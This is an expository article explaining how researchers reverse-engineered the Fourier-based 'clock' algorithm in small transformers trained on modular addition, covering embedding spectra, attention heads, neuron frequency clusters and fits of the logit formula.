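# Reverse-engineering Fourier-based circuits in trained neural networks

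## Modular addition, the network and the Fourier transform

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by repeated small corrections, so nobody writes down how the network gets its answers, even if they are all correct. Reverse-engineering the network means recovering that procedure from the weights and the activations, the intermediate numbers computed when the network runs. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that together carry out one computation.

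Some of the most closely studied circuits come from small networks that add whole numbers on a scale that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. These networks turn each number into a few waves and combine the waves to get the sum. The Fourier transform is the mathematical tool for finding such waves, which is why the circuits are called "Fourier-based".

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares reverse-engineering a neural network to working out what a compiled program does without its source code. The weights correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor, and the activations to the memory. Reverse-engineering a program requires finding which pieces of memory form a variable and what each variable represents, and Olah argues that this step is also central for networks. Bereska and Gavves (2024),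 in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. Modular addition is one of the few tasks where researchers have tried to meet this demanding standard.

### The task and the origin of the research

In modular addition, counting returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number p, called the modulus. With p = 13, the sum of 9 and 7 is 16, which is 3 more than 13, so the answer is 3. The inputs a and b and the output c are all whole numbers from 0 to p − 1.

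The task entered this literature through *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to fill in the missing entries of operation tables, most of them modulo 97. Every number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. In one run on modular division, with half the table as training data, accuracy on that half was close to perfect within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to catch up, and Power and colleagues named this puzzling late jump grokking.

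Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers lay on a ring, and lines joining each number to the one 8 places later traced the ring. This was a clue to how the network worked, but it didn't explain how the network gets from two points on the ring to a third.

Tom Lieberum then reduced the setup to a one-layer transformer and noticed that its internal activations were periodic. Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights and posted a first account in 2022. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the full account and also uses the algorithm to divide grokking into phases. Nobody had built the algorithm into the network or steered training towards it.

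Modular addition is a practical task for this kind of work. Nanda and colleagues mostly used p = 113, which gives only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a computer can run them all. Image and language networks have far too many possible inputs for that, and Olah lists using toy networks with few input dimensions as one way around this problem. The right answer also has an exact formula, so a researcher can write down rival algorithms in full and compare each with the weights. Power and colleagues point out that a single graphics processor can reproduce such experiments quickly, which makes it easy to retrain a network from a different random start and see what changes. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) still call modular addition a "canonical" problem for studying how networks learn.

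### The network

The one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues reads three symbols, "a", "b" and "=", and gives its answer at the position of the "=".

The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E has a column of 128 numbers for each possible input. Multiplying W_E by a one-hot vector picks out one column, so the embedding is a lookup table, and training can put any values into it. The network also adds a learned vector for each position in the sequence.

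At this stage the vectors for a and b are still at separate positions, and attention combines them. Each of four attention heads takes a weighted average of the vectors at the three positions, transforms it and adds the result to the vector at "=". The weights depend on a and b, so a head can do more than add the two embeddings. On average, only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight falls on "=", so each head in effect mixes a with b.

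The combined vector goes to a layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron computes its pre-activation, a weighted sum of the vector's 128 numbers plus a constant. It then applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two more matrices, W_out and W_U, convert the 512 results into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer c. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

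Because nothing nonlinear happens between W_out and W_U, their product does the same work as the pair:

W_L = W_U W_out

This is the neuron-logit map, a table with 113 rows and 512 columns that shows how much each neuron raises or lowers the score of each answer. The network also has a skip connection, which carries the combined vector round the neurons and straight to W_U. When Nanda and colleagues set that path to zero, accuracy was unchanged and the loss (the measure of error that training lowers) went from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. The loss had risen nearly fourfold but was still tiny, and they judged it safe to treat the logits as W_L times the neuron activations. They could not drop the similar path round the attention heads, because without it the loss rose to 19.1, much worse than guessing.

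They trained the network on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes. It soon fitted those pairs perfectly, but it took about 10,000 passes to answer nearly all the others correctly. The rest of this account concerns the finished network.

### The discrete Fourier transform

Take any list of p numbers, one for each x from 0 to p − 1. It might be one row of W_E, which gives a single coordinate of the embedding for every possible input. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) rewrites the list as a constant plus a sum of waves. For odd p,

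f(x) = A_0 + Σ [ A_k cos(w_k x) + B_k sin(w_k x) ], with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2 and w_k = 2πk/p.

The whole number k is the frequency: the wave goes through k complete cycles as x runs once round from 0 to p. A_0 is the average of the list, and the other coefficients measure how closely the list follows each wave:

A_k = (2/p) Σ f(x) cos(w_k x)

B_k = (2/p) Σ f(x) sin(w_k x)

The sums run over all x from 0 to p − 1. The overall strength of frequency k is √(A_k² + B_k²). The split between cosine and sine determines only the wave's phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts.

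For p = 13, one constant and six pairs give 13 coefficients for 13 values, so the DFT describes the same list in other coordinates without adding or losing information. It works on any list, whether or not waves had anything to do with how the list arose. The informative part is how the strength spreads over the frequencies. The list cos(w_5 x) has all of its strength at k = 5, while a list with a single 1 and twelve 0s has the same strength, 2/13, at all six frequencies. A table of arbitrary numbers will usually be closer to the second case, so a trained table with only a few strong frequencies needs an explanation.

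The frequencies stop at (p − 1)/2 because the higher ones repeat the lower ones. Between whole numbers, a wave of frequency 8 wiggles faster than a wave of frequency 5. But with p = 13 the network only ever has values at whole numbers, and there

cos(2π · 8x/13) = cos(2πx − 2π · 5x/13) = cos(2π · 5x/13)

since 2πx is a whole number of turns. The sine at frequency 8 is the sine at frequency 5 with its sign reversed. A list of real numbers thus has the same strength at k and at p − k, and no measurement can separate the two. For p = 113 this leaves 56 distinct frequencies, and those are the ones that Nanda and colleagues plot.

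### Adding numbers by adding angles

A frequency k places each number on a circle, at the angle w_k times the number. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding two angles, and the wrap-around costs nothing, because going up by p adds k full turns and ends at the same point. The difficulty is that the network holds an angle as a cosine and a sine, and nobody can get the cosine of a sum by adding cosines. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b, so that α + β is w_k(a + b), the angle of the sum. School trigonometry supplies the rule:

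cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

A third identity, of the same kind, compares the sum with a candidate answer:

cos(w_k(a + b − c)) = cos(w_k(a + b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a + b)) sin(w_k c)

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues attribute to the network uses all three.

1. For each of a few key frequencies k, the embedding matrix turns a into cos α and sin α, and b into cos β and sin β.
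2. The attention heads and the ReLU neurons combine these into cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)).
3. The neuron-logit map gives each candidate c the score Σ cos(w_k(a + b − c)), summed over the key frequencies.

This algorithm is called Fourier multiplication, or the clock. The middle step is the hard one, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and no purely linear operation can do that. A transformer can do it only in the attention heads and the neurons. The other steps are linear. Embedding is a lookup, and in the last step cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants for a fixed c, so W_L can hold them as weights.

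In the example with p = 13, a = 9 and b = 7, one step at frequency 1 is 360/13, or about 27.7 degrees. The number 9 lies at 249.2 degrees, with cosine −0.355 and sine −0.935. The number 7 lies at 193.8 degrees, with cosine −0.971 and sine −0.239. The first identity gives

(−0.355)(−0.971) − (−0.935)(−0.239) ≈ 0.12

and the second gives 0.99. Those are the cosine and sine of 83.1 degrees, which is three steps round the circle. The multiplication has done the addition and also thrown away the surplus 13.

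The score for c = 3 at this frequency is cos(0) = 1, the largest value a cosine can have. The neighbouring answers 2 and 4 are one step away and score cos(27.7°), or 0.89, so the correct answer leads by only a small margin. Choosing another frequency doesn't widen the margin when p is prime, because a different k only rearranges the same cosines among the wrong answers. With k = 5 alone, for example, 2 and 4 drop to −0.75, but 8 and 11 score 0.89.

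Adding the two waves does help, since the answers that do well on one do badly on the other.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.14 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 7 and 12 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −1.33 |
| 8 and 11 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| 9 and 10 | −0.97 | −0.35 | −1.33 |

(Each entry is rounded separately.) The correct answer now scores 2 and the best wrong answers score 0.69, so the lead has grown from 0.11 to 1.31. With all six frequencies, the correct answer would score 6 and every other answer would score exactly −0.5.

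The size of the lead matters because the network converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating them. If the scores above are logits, a lead of 0.11 makes the correct answer only 1.12 times as probable as the next most probable answer, while a lead of 1.31 makes it 3.7 times as probable. A network could also get a lead of 1.31 from a single wave by making it more than eleven times as tall, but that would require larger weights, which the training setup penalises.

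At p = 113 the problem is worse, because a single wave scores the correct answer only about 0.0015 above the next-best answers. Nanda and colleagues show that their network gets a larger lead by adding waves at five key frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies, 0.994 and 0.961, but its score at frequency 52 is negative, which lowers its total. The waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere, which physicists call constructive and destructive interference.

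### Three claims to test

This arithmetic proves only that the algorithm would work. Whether a trained network runs it is an empirical question, involving separate claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the network contains waves. A DFT of the weights and activations can settle that, but the network might still not use the waves. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the embeddings have sizeable strength at six frequencies, but only five seem to play a significant part later in the network.

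That the network uses its waves is a causal claim, so to support it a researcher has to intervene on the network, for instance by deleting one frequency and checking whether the answers get worse.

A network could contain waves and depend on them, yet combine them by a different rule from the one in the three steps. The "pizza" algorithm, which works from the average of two points on the circle, is one such rule. He and colleagues studied a simpler network with no attention and derived the logits for an idealised version of it, in which squaring replaces ReLU and every frequency has the same number of neurons. Each neuron's contribution includes the wave cos(w_k(a + b − c)), but multiplied by cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), which depends on the difference between the inputs and is not part of the three-step algorithm. When the contributions of all the neurons are added up, this multiplier leaves two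 false peaks, at 2a and 2b modulo p, each half as high as the true one. For 9 + 7 modulo 13, the false peaks would be at 5 and 1, but the correct answer, 3, would still have the highest logit, so a test of accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

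## Finding the frequencies in the embeddings

To check whether a network contains waves, researchers need only the embedding matrix and a DFT. The settings they choose before training affect how clearly the waves show up.

### The training settings

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. They ran 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs, with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the updates from the training data offset the shrinkage.

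If the modulus p is prime, every frequency places the numbers at p separate points on its circle, and the frequencies differ only in the order of the numbers round it. If the modulus is not prime, a frequency that shares a factor with it places several numbers at the same point. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) give the example of frequency 11 modulo 66, which places 11 numbers at each of only 6 points. On its own, this frequency determines only the remainder of the answer after division by 6. The networks they trained on this modulus favoured frequencies that share a factor with it.

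Weight decay makes the network generalise. Without it or some other penalty on complexity, Nanda and colleagues' networks memorised the training pairs but never generalised. The amount needed depends on the modulus. At p = 53, where there are fewer pairs to memorise, networks generalised with a weight decay of 5 but never with 1.

Training on 30% of the pairs matters mainly for studying grokking. With 10% or 20%, the network had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs, and with 60% or more it generalised at once. All the one-layer networks that generalised used the Fourier algorithm, so a researcher who only wants the finished circuit can train on more data and get it sooner.

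Most transformers contain layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each vector to a standard size between layers. Nanda and colleagues left it out to keep their setup minimal and gave no further reason. Leaving it out lets a researcher multiply W_out and W_U into a single matrix, W_L. The network uses separate matrices to embed the input numbers and to score answers, so a frequency in W_E does not necessarily appear at the output.

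### From the embedding matrix to a spectrum

The procedure has four steps.

1. Remove the column for the "=" symbol from W_E, which leaves 113 columns, one for each number.
2. Apply the DFT to each of the 128 rows, so that x runs over the input numbers.
3. For each frequency, square the cosine and sine coefficients and add the squares over all 128 rows.
4. Plot the 56 totals, or their square roots, against k.

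Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, a notebook that replicates the analysis in code, found the second step counter-intuitive. The wave appears when a researcher follows one coordinate as the input goes from 0 to 112. A column, the whole vector for one number, is the more natural thing to look at, but it has no wave because the order of its 128 coordinates is arbitrary.

The squaring in the third step stops the rows from cancelling. Without it, if one row holds cos(w_5 x) and another holds −cos(w_5 x), their coefficients add to zero, although both rows are pure waves. Rotating the embedding space also leaves the sum of squares unchanged, which is useful because there is no reason to expect the waves to line up with particular coordinates.

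Six frequencies were much stronger than the rest in the trained W_E. Five were the key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and Nanda and colleagues leave out the sixth because it has no significant strength in W_L. For their other networks, they identified the key frequencies directly from W_L. Four more networks, which differed from the main one only in their random seed, had three or four key frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53, so the frequencies a network uses depend on its random seed.

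*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case, a network with six circles in its embeddings. Removing three of them lowered its accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. A tall bar in the spectrum of W_E therefore shows only that the network may use that frequency, and a researcher has to follow it through the later matrices to learn whether it affects the answer.

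Nanda and colleagues compare networks using the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if every frequency has the same strength and close to 1 if a single frequency has nearly all of it. If five of the 56 frequencies had equal strength and the rest had none, it would be 0.91. In six one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the pairs, the coefficient was between 0.62 and 0.80 for W_E. It was higher for W_L in all six, as one would expect if some of the strength in the embeddings never reaches the output.

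### What an untrained network looks like

A few tall bars mean little unless they are taller than chance would produce. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* that a randomly initialised embedding has roughly the same strength at every frequency. If the entries of an untrained 128-row matrix are independent draws from one normal distribution, the total at each frequency is a sum of 256 squared draws, and its standard deviation is only about 9% of its average. Chance therefore doesn't explain a bar many times taller than its neighbours.

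A single row is much less reliable evidence. It gives only two squared draws per frequency, so even in an untrained matrix, the tallest of the 56 bars averages 4.6 times the mean.

Finding a circle by searching for one is even weaker evidence of learned structure. Ding and colleagues show that when the vectors have at least p coordinates, a random embedding contains a perfect circle of any chosen frequency in some plane. The circle imposes 2p linear equations, and the two directions that define the plane give two unknowns per coordinate, which is enough to solve them. Nanda and colleagues' network has 128 coordinates for 113 numbers, so a search could have found a circle before training. Training changes how much of the matrix's strength lies in a few of those planes.

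### Principal components and the order of the numbers

Another way to look for circles is to plot the embedding vectors along two of their principal components, the directions in which they spread out most. If one frequency dominates both components, the numbers lie on a circle.

Neighbours on that circle are usually not consecutive numbers. Moving one place round it adds 2π/p to the angle, so the step d between neighbours has to satisfy

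kd ≡ 1 (mod p)

which means that kd leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. This d is the inverse of k. For p = 13 and k = 5 the inverse is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40 = 3 × 13 + 1. The numbers then come in the order

0, 8, 3, 11, 6, 1, 9, 4, 12, 7, 2, 10, 5

and back to 0. The ring that Power and colleagues plotted in 2022 also ran in steps of 8. If its modulus was 97, as in most of their tables, its frequency was 12, since 8 × 12 is 96, one short of 97, and the shortfall only reverses the direction of travel.

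McCracken and colleagues use this to plot neurons. They list the numbers in steps of d, which turns a wave of frequency k into a wave of frequency 1. In the example, position j holds the number 8j, whose angle is 2π · 40j/13. Dropping the whole turns leaves 2πj/13. Plotted this way, neurons from three differently built networks, each with its own frequency, show the same single wave. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) applies the same reordering to pairs of inputs before computing principal components.

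Researchers cannot use reordering to discover a frequency, because they have to know k to find d. Reordering also simplifies only one frequency at a time. For example, listing the numbers in steps of 8 turns frequency 5 into frequency 1, but also turns frequency 1 into frequency 5.

Principal components are also a poor tool for discovery, because the method ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, regardless of frequency. Adjacent components can therefore belong to different waves. Plotting two such components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the path of a point that swings from side to side at one rate and up and down at another, so a plot can show waves without showing a circle. McCracken and colleagues illustrate this with a network that had learned frequencies 8, 25, 35 and 42, in which pairs of components formed circles if their frequencies matched and Lissajous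 curves if they didn't. Such curves also occur in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives them from principal components that are themselves Fourier waves.

If two frequencies have equal strength, the principal components may not be single waves. The embeddings then vary equally in every direction of the space that the two circles span, so principal component analysis may return any set of perpendicular directions in that space. With p = 13, one component could be cos(w_1 x) + cos(w_5 x) and another cos(w_1 x) − cos(w_5 x). Neither would look like a wave of one frequency, although the DFT of W_E would show two clean bars. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on one network, judged principal components "a loose approximation" of the Fourier circles, and used the DFT.

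### When the embeddings show no peaks

The DFT of W_E also cannot reveal a Fourier circuit in a network with no embedding matrix. McCracken and colleagues trained several such networks, in which the one-hot vectors go straight to the neurons. Researchers have to apply the DFT to the neurons instead, for example to each neuron's pre-activation as one input varies.

Ding and colleagues froze random embeddings for p = 59 and trained only the later layers. The loss on unseen pairs was much lower when the embedding vectors had more than 59 coordinates than when they had somewhat fewer. A wide enough random embedding already contains every circle the later layers could use, and its Fourier spectrum stays flat throughout training.

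A trained embedding can also have a nearly flat Fourier spectrum. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. The Gini coefficient of W_E was only 0.19 to 0.26, yet the networks that generalised answered at least 99.6% of unseen pairs correctly. In those with a dropout rate of one half, a sum of waves cos(w_k(a + b − c)) explained 86% to 89% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training and that dropout favours redundancy. For operations other than addition, a flat spectrum may only mean that the ordinary DFT is the wrong transform.

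### Networks whose embeddings are not circles

Zhong and colleagues found that many accurate networks had embeddings that did not look like circles. They trained transformers for 20,000 epochs on 80% of the pairs, with p = 59 and a weight decay of 2, choosing the small modulus and large share of data to speed up training. They defined a circularity score to sort the results automatically.

The score uses the first four principal components of the embeddings. Write v_l(x) for the value of component l at the number x. Then

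circularity = (1/4) Σ_l max_k [ 2 |Σ_x v_l(x) e^(2πikx/p)|² / (p Σ_x v_l(x)²) ]

where l runs from 1 to 4, x runs from 0 to p − 1, and the complex exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine together. The expression in square brackets is the share of a component's variation that a single wave of frequency k reproduces. The score takes the best k for each component and averages the four shares, so it reaches 1 when all four components are pure waves. Zhong and colleagues called a network circular if it scored at least 99.5%.

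| Layers in the transformer | Share of networks that were circular |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

Zhong and colleagues kept only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the held-out pairs, so failed training does not explain the low shares. The one-layer figure combines networks with widths from 32 to 512 and attention ranging from normal to completely fixed, so it is not an estimate for the network of Nanda and colleagues. One non-circular network had a first component that looked like a straight line once the numbers were reordered, and another had a three-dimensional looping curve. Zhong and colleagues left these cases for later study.

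McCracken and colleagues claim that the odd shapes come from plotting components of different frequencies against each other. This explains many of the strange plots but not a low score, because the score is calculated for each component separately. Four pure waves at four different frequencies would score 100%, even though no two of them form a circle. A network that scores below the threshold has at least one component that is not a pure wave.

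Mixing between frequencies of similar strength could produce such components, and the threshold allows very little of it. The component cos(w_1 x) + cos(w_5 x) scores only 50%. The network would fail if each of the four components drew just over 0.5% of its variation from a second frequency, which would happen if each direction were turned by little more than 4 degrees. An embedding made only of a few waves can therefore count as non-circular. The straight line is harder to explain this way. The best single wave reproduces about 61% of a straight line's variation, and the rest is spread over many higher frequencies in fixed proportions, which a chance mixture of a few waves is unlikely to match.

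Evidence from the neurons and logits also suggests that the threshold undercounts Fourier solutions. Nanda and colleagues concluded that all five of the two-layer transformers they examined used some version of the Fourier algorithm, with waves explaining 84% to 92% of the variance in the logits. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers of one to four layers on Zhong and colleagues' design, and single waves fitted the first-layer neurons closely at every depth. Both results would be surprising if about nine in ten deeper networks worked without waves. But the studies used different training settings, so we can't infer from them how many of the rejected networks were Fourier solutions. A fairer count would leave out principal components and measure the share of W_E's total strength in its few tallest bars, because mixing between components cannot change that share. It would still miss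 networks like those trained with dropout, whose waves are clearer in the logits than in the embeddings.

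## Tracing the frequencies from attention to the output

The tall bars in W_E show which frequencies to look for, but tracing them through the rest of the network also requires its activations. Balcells runs all 12,769 pairs through the same trained network that Nanda and colleagues used and records every activation. Each activation has one value per pair, so its values fill a 113 × 113 grid with a along one side and b along the other. When plotted, the grids for attention weights and neurons show regular, repeating patterns.

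### What the four attention heads do

A head's attention can be plotted as a grid over the inputs a and b, where each cell shows the weight the head gives to a when it computes its output at the "=" position. Almost no weight falls on "=" itself, so b gets the remainder. Averaged over all inputs, a and b each get about half, but the split varies from pair to pair. In head 0, the weight on a rises and falls 35 times as a goes from 0 to 113. Each cycle is only about 3.2 numbers long, so a DFT of the grid is a more reliable way to find the frequency than counting stripes by eye.

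Nanda and colleagues found that one formula fits the weight on a in all four heads:

A(a, b) = 0.5 + r [cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)] + s [sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)]

The frequency k and the constants r and s differ between heads. To measure the fit, they used the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured value, ŷ is the formula's value and ȳ is the average of the measured values.

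| Head | k | r | s | FVE | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.03% | Multiplies waves |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.49% | Enlarges the embeddings |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.07% | Multiplies waves |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.91% | Enlarges the embeddings |

The formula follows from the model's weights. A head scores each position by comparing its vector with the vector at "=", which is the same for every input. The score therefore depends only on the number at that position and can be stored in a lookup table C with 113 entries. In each head, a single wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance in this table. The head then turns the two scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so the weight on a is σ(C[a] − C[b]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve. Over the range of the differences, about −5 to 5, a straight line explains 97.5%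 of the variance. Replacing the curve with this line approximates the attention weight on a as 0.5 plus the difference between two waves.

The head uses these weights to average two vectors, e(a) and e(b), which are transformed copies of the embeddings. If f is the wave in its attention formula, so that A = 0.5 + f(a) − f(b), its output is

A e(a) + (1 − A) e(b) = ½ [e(a) + e(b)] + [f(a) − f(b)] [e(a) − e(b)]

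The last term multiplies waves in a by waves in b, giving the products used in the angle-addition rule. Suppose f is a cosine and one coordinate of e is a sine of the same frequency. Multiplying out the brackets gives, apart from a minus sign, cos(w_k a) sin(w_k b) + sin(w_k a) cos(w_k b), which is sin(w_k(a + b)). For 9 + 7 modulo 13 at frequency 1, this is again 0.99, the sine of the answer's angle. The multiplication also produces waves in a alone and in b alone, at twice the frequency.

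In heads 0 and 2, e consists almost entirely of waves at the head's own attention frequency, so these heads produce products at frequencies 35 and 52. Heads 1 and 3 apply nearly the same transformation to the embeddings and pass on all five key frequencies. Their constants r and s have nearly equal sizes and opposite signs, so when the network adds their outputs, the products cancel and e(a) + e(b) remains. Nanda and colleagues conclude that these two heads make the embeddings larger. They speculate that weight decay keeps W_E small and that the heads compensate for this.

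On this account, attention supplies products at only two of the five key frequencies. The products at 14, 41 and 42 must come from the ReLU neurons, the only other nonlinear step. *On the geometry and topology of representations* describes later transformers similarly, with attention acting as a weak nonlinearity. Some first-layer neurons in those networks had a component that depended on a + b, but the best simple description of the layer was still a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b.

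### The two-dimensional DFT

The logits depend on both inputs, so analysing them requires a two-dimensional DFT, which transforms the grid along a and then along b. It rewrites the grid as a sum of terms g(a)h(b), where g and h are each the constant 1, a cosine or a sine. There are 113 choices for each, which gives 12,769 terms. The grid has the same number of values, so the transform again loses no information.

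Each of the 113 candidate answers has its own grid of logits. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each grid and measured each term's strength as the square root of the sum of its 113 squared coefficients. Only 20 of the 12,769 terms had significant strength.

The clock algorithm predicts this number. Its logits contain cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)), which the angle-addition identities express in terms of four products, each the cosine or sine of w_k a times the cosine or sine of w_k b.

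The five key frequencies have four products each, and these 20 products appear on a plot as five 2 × 2 blocks. Waves in a alone or b alone are absent, as are products of two different frequencies, such as cos(w_14 a) cos(w_35 b).

The same four products can build waves in either a + b or a − b, so the presence of the 20 terms isn't enough to show that the logits depend on a + b. For example, subtracting the product of the two sines from the product of the two cosines gives cos(w_k(a + b)), while adding the two products gives cos(w_k(a − b)). The two cases differ in the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients, and a plot of strengths doesn't show signs.

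### Ten directions in the neuron-logit map

Nanda and colleagues recovered the signs by working back from W_L, which has one column for each neuron. They applied a DFT down each column, with the candidate answer c in place of x. For each frequency k, this gives two lists of 512 numbers, where u_k holds the amount of cos(w_k c) in each neuron's column and v_k holds the amount of sin(w_k c).

Keeping only the five key frequencies gives an approximation for the entry in row c and column m:

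W_L[c, m] ≈ Σ ( cos(w_k c) u_k[m] + sin(w_k c) v_k[m] )

The part of W_L that this formula misses is less than 0.55% of the size of the whole matrix, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With 113 rows, W_L could have a rank of up to 113, but a matrix of rank 10 approximates it closely. The logits therefore depend almost entirely on ten weighted sums of the neurons.

The next step is to find out what those ten sums contain. *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher's notes on the work, sets out the procedure, here applied to u_14:

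1. For each pair (a, b), multiply each neuron's activation by its entry in u_14 and add up the 512 results.
2. Arrange the 12,769 sums in a grid.
3. Apply the two-dimensional DFT to the grid.

If the clock account is right, all pairs with the same sum should give the same value. The notes use the pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4) as an example. With α for w_14 a and β for w_14 b, the two largest terms that Nanda and colleagues found for u_14 were

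44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β ≈ 44.1 cos(α + β)

This is the angle-addition rule for cosines, with the correct minus sign. If the two coefficients were equal in size, these terms would not depend on a − b. The difference between 44.6 and 43.6 adds a wave in a − b with an amplitude of 0.5, about 1% of the main wave's amplitude.

The single wave 44.1 cos(w_14(a + b)) explains 93.2% of the variance in the grid. The other 6.8% must come mainly from smaller terms that the formula leaves out, because the wave in a − b is much too small to account for it. For v_14, both coefficients are 44.1 and are joined by a plus sign, as the rule for sines requires, and the fraction of variance explained is 93.5%. Across all ten directions, this fraction ranges from 93.2% to 98.2%.

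This analysis doesn't explain how the network computes a + b, as *Neel’s Modular Arithmetic Model* points out. The paper also objects that the analysis shows only that the sum is present by the end, which the network's accuracy had already shown. However, the projections show much more than accuracy does. The idealised network of He and colleagues would also give correct answers, but each of its projections would contain waves in 2a and 2b as well, and a single wave in a + b would explain only two thirds of the variance. The measured values of 93% and above don't fit that network.

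### Neurons with a single frequency

Each of the ten sums combines hundreds of neurons, so a sum could be a clean wave even if the individual neurons are messy. To check this, Balcells subtracts each neuron's average activation and then applies the two-dimensional DFT. Each frequency has eight terms: a cosine and a sine in a, a cosine and a sine in b, and the four products. Adding the squares of the eight coefficients gives the frequency's strength in the neuron, and each neuron is assigned its strongest frequency.

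A sum of these eight terms and a constant is a degree-2 polynomial, because no term multiplies more than two waves. Nanda and colleagues found that for 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), such a polynomial at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Eight terms out of nearly 13,000 would explain, on average, less than 0.1% of the variance in a random grid.

Balcells gets the same count of 433 and divides it into frequency clusters:

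| Key frequency | Neurons in the cluster |
|---|---|
| 14 | 44 |
| 35 | 93 |
| 41 | 145 |
| 42 | 87 |
| 52 | 64 |

Balcells reports that the dominant frequency explains 93% to 100% of the variance in these neurons. Those percentages are probably slightly too high, because the calculation omits products of two different frequencies from the total.

The clusters also stay separate on the way to the output. The 44 columns of W_L for the frequency-14 cluster have sizable components only along the cosine and sine of frequency 14. Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern in the other clusters. The network therefore runs five calculations in parallel, one for each key frequency, and adds their results in the logits.

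Individual neurons contain waves in a alone and b alone, but the logits don't, so these waves must cancel when W_L adds up the neurons. For instance, if one neuron contains cos(w_k a) plus a useful product and another contains −cos(w_k a) plus the same product, adding them with equal weights leaves only the product. Each neuron in this network therefore computes only part of the result, and the clean wave in a + b appears in the sum over the neuron's cluster.

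In the network of He and colleagues, each of the 512 neurons had a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. This result is not directly comparable with the 433 out of 512 neurons in the transformer, because He and colleagues took the DFT of the weights, not of the neurons' outputs after ReLU.

### The fit of the whole formula

Together, these steps give a formula for every logit. It is the score from the clock algorithm, with a separate height h_k for each wave:

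logit of c ≈ Σ h_k cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The five heights h_k are the only adjustable numbers in the formula. Nanda and colleagues fitted them by least squares to the logits of all 113 answers for all 12,769 pairs, more than 1.4 million values. The formula explained 95% of the variance.

Most of the missing 5% probably comes from the neurons. W_L matches its waves almost perfectly, whereas a single wave misses 2% to 7% of the variance in each of the ten sums. This is plausible because training can put any values into W_L, but the neurons' waves have to come from the straight pieces of ReLU. The missing part doesn't seem to help the network, since the loss falls when the formula replaces the logits.

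The same analysis worked on four networks trained from other random seeds, where the FVE for the separate directions was between 92.7% and 99.3%. The fit was worse in some networks trained on a different share of the pairs. In one trained on 80% of them, the formula explained only 63.9% of the variance in the logits, although single waves explained an average of 94.1% in the separate directions. This could happen if the list of key frequencies, 38 and 41, is missing one. In another network, trained on 40% of the pairs, the average over eight directions was 83.3% with a standard deviation of 26.1 points, about what would result if seven directions fitted well and one hardly fitted at all. Nanda and colleagues count both networks as variants of the same algorithm. Researchers should report the fit for each direction separately, because an average can hide a direction that the algorithm doesn't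 explain.

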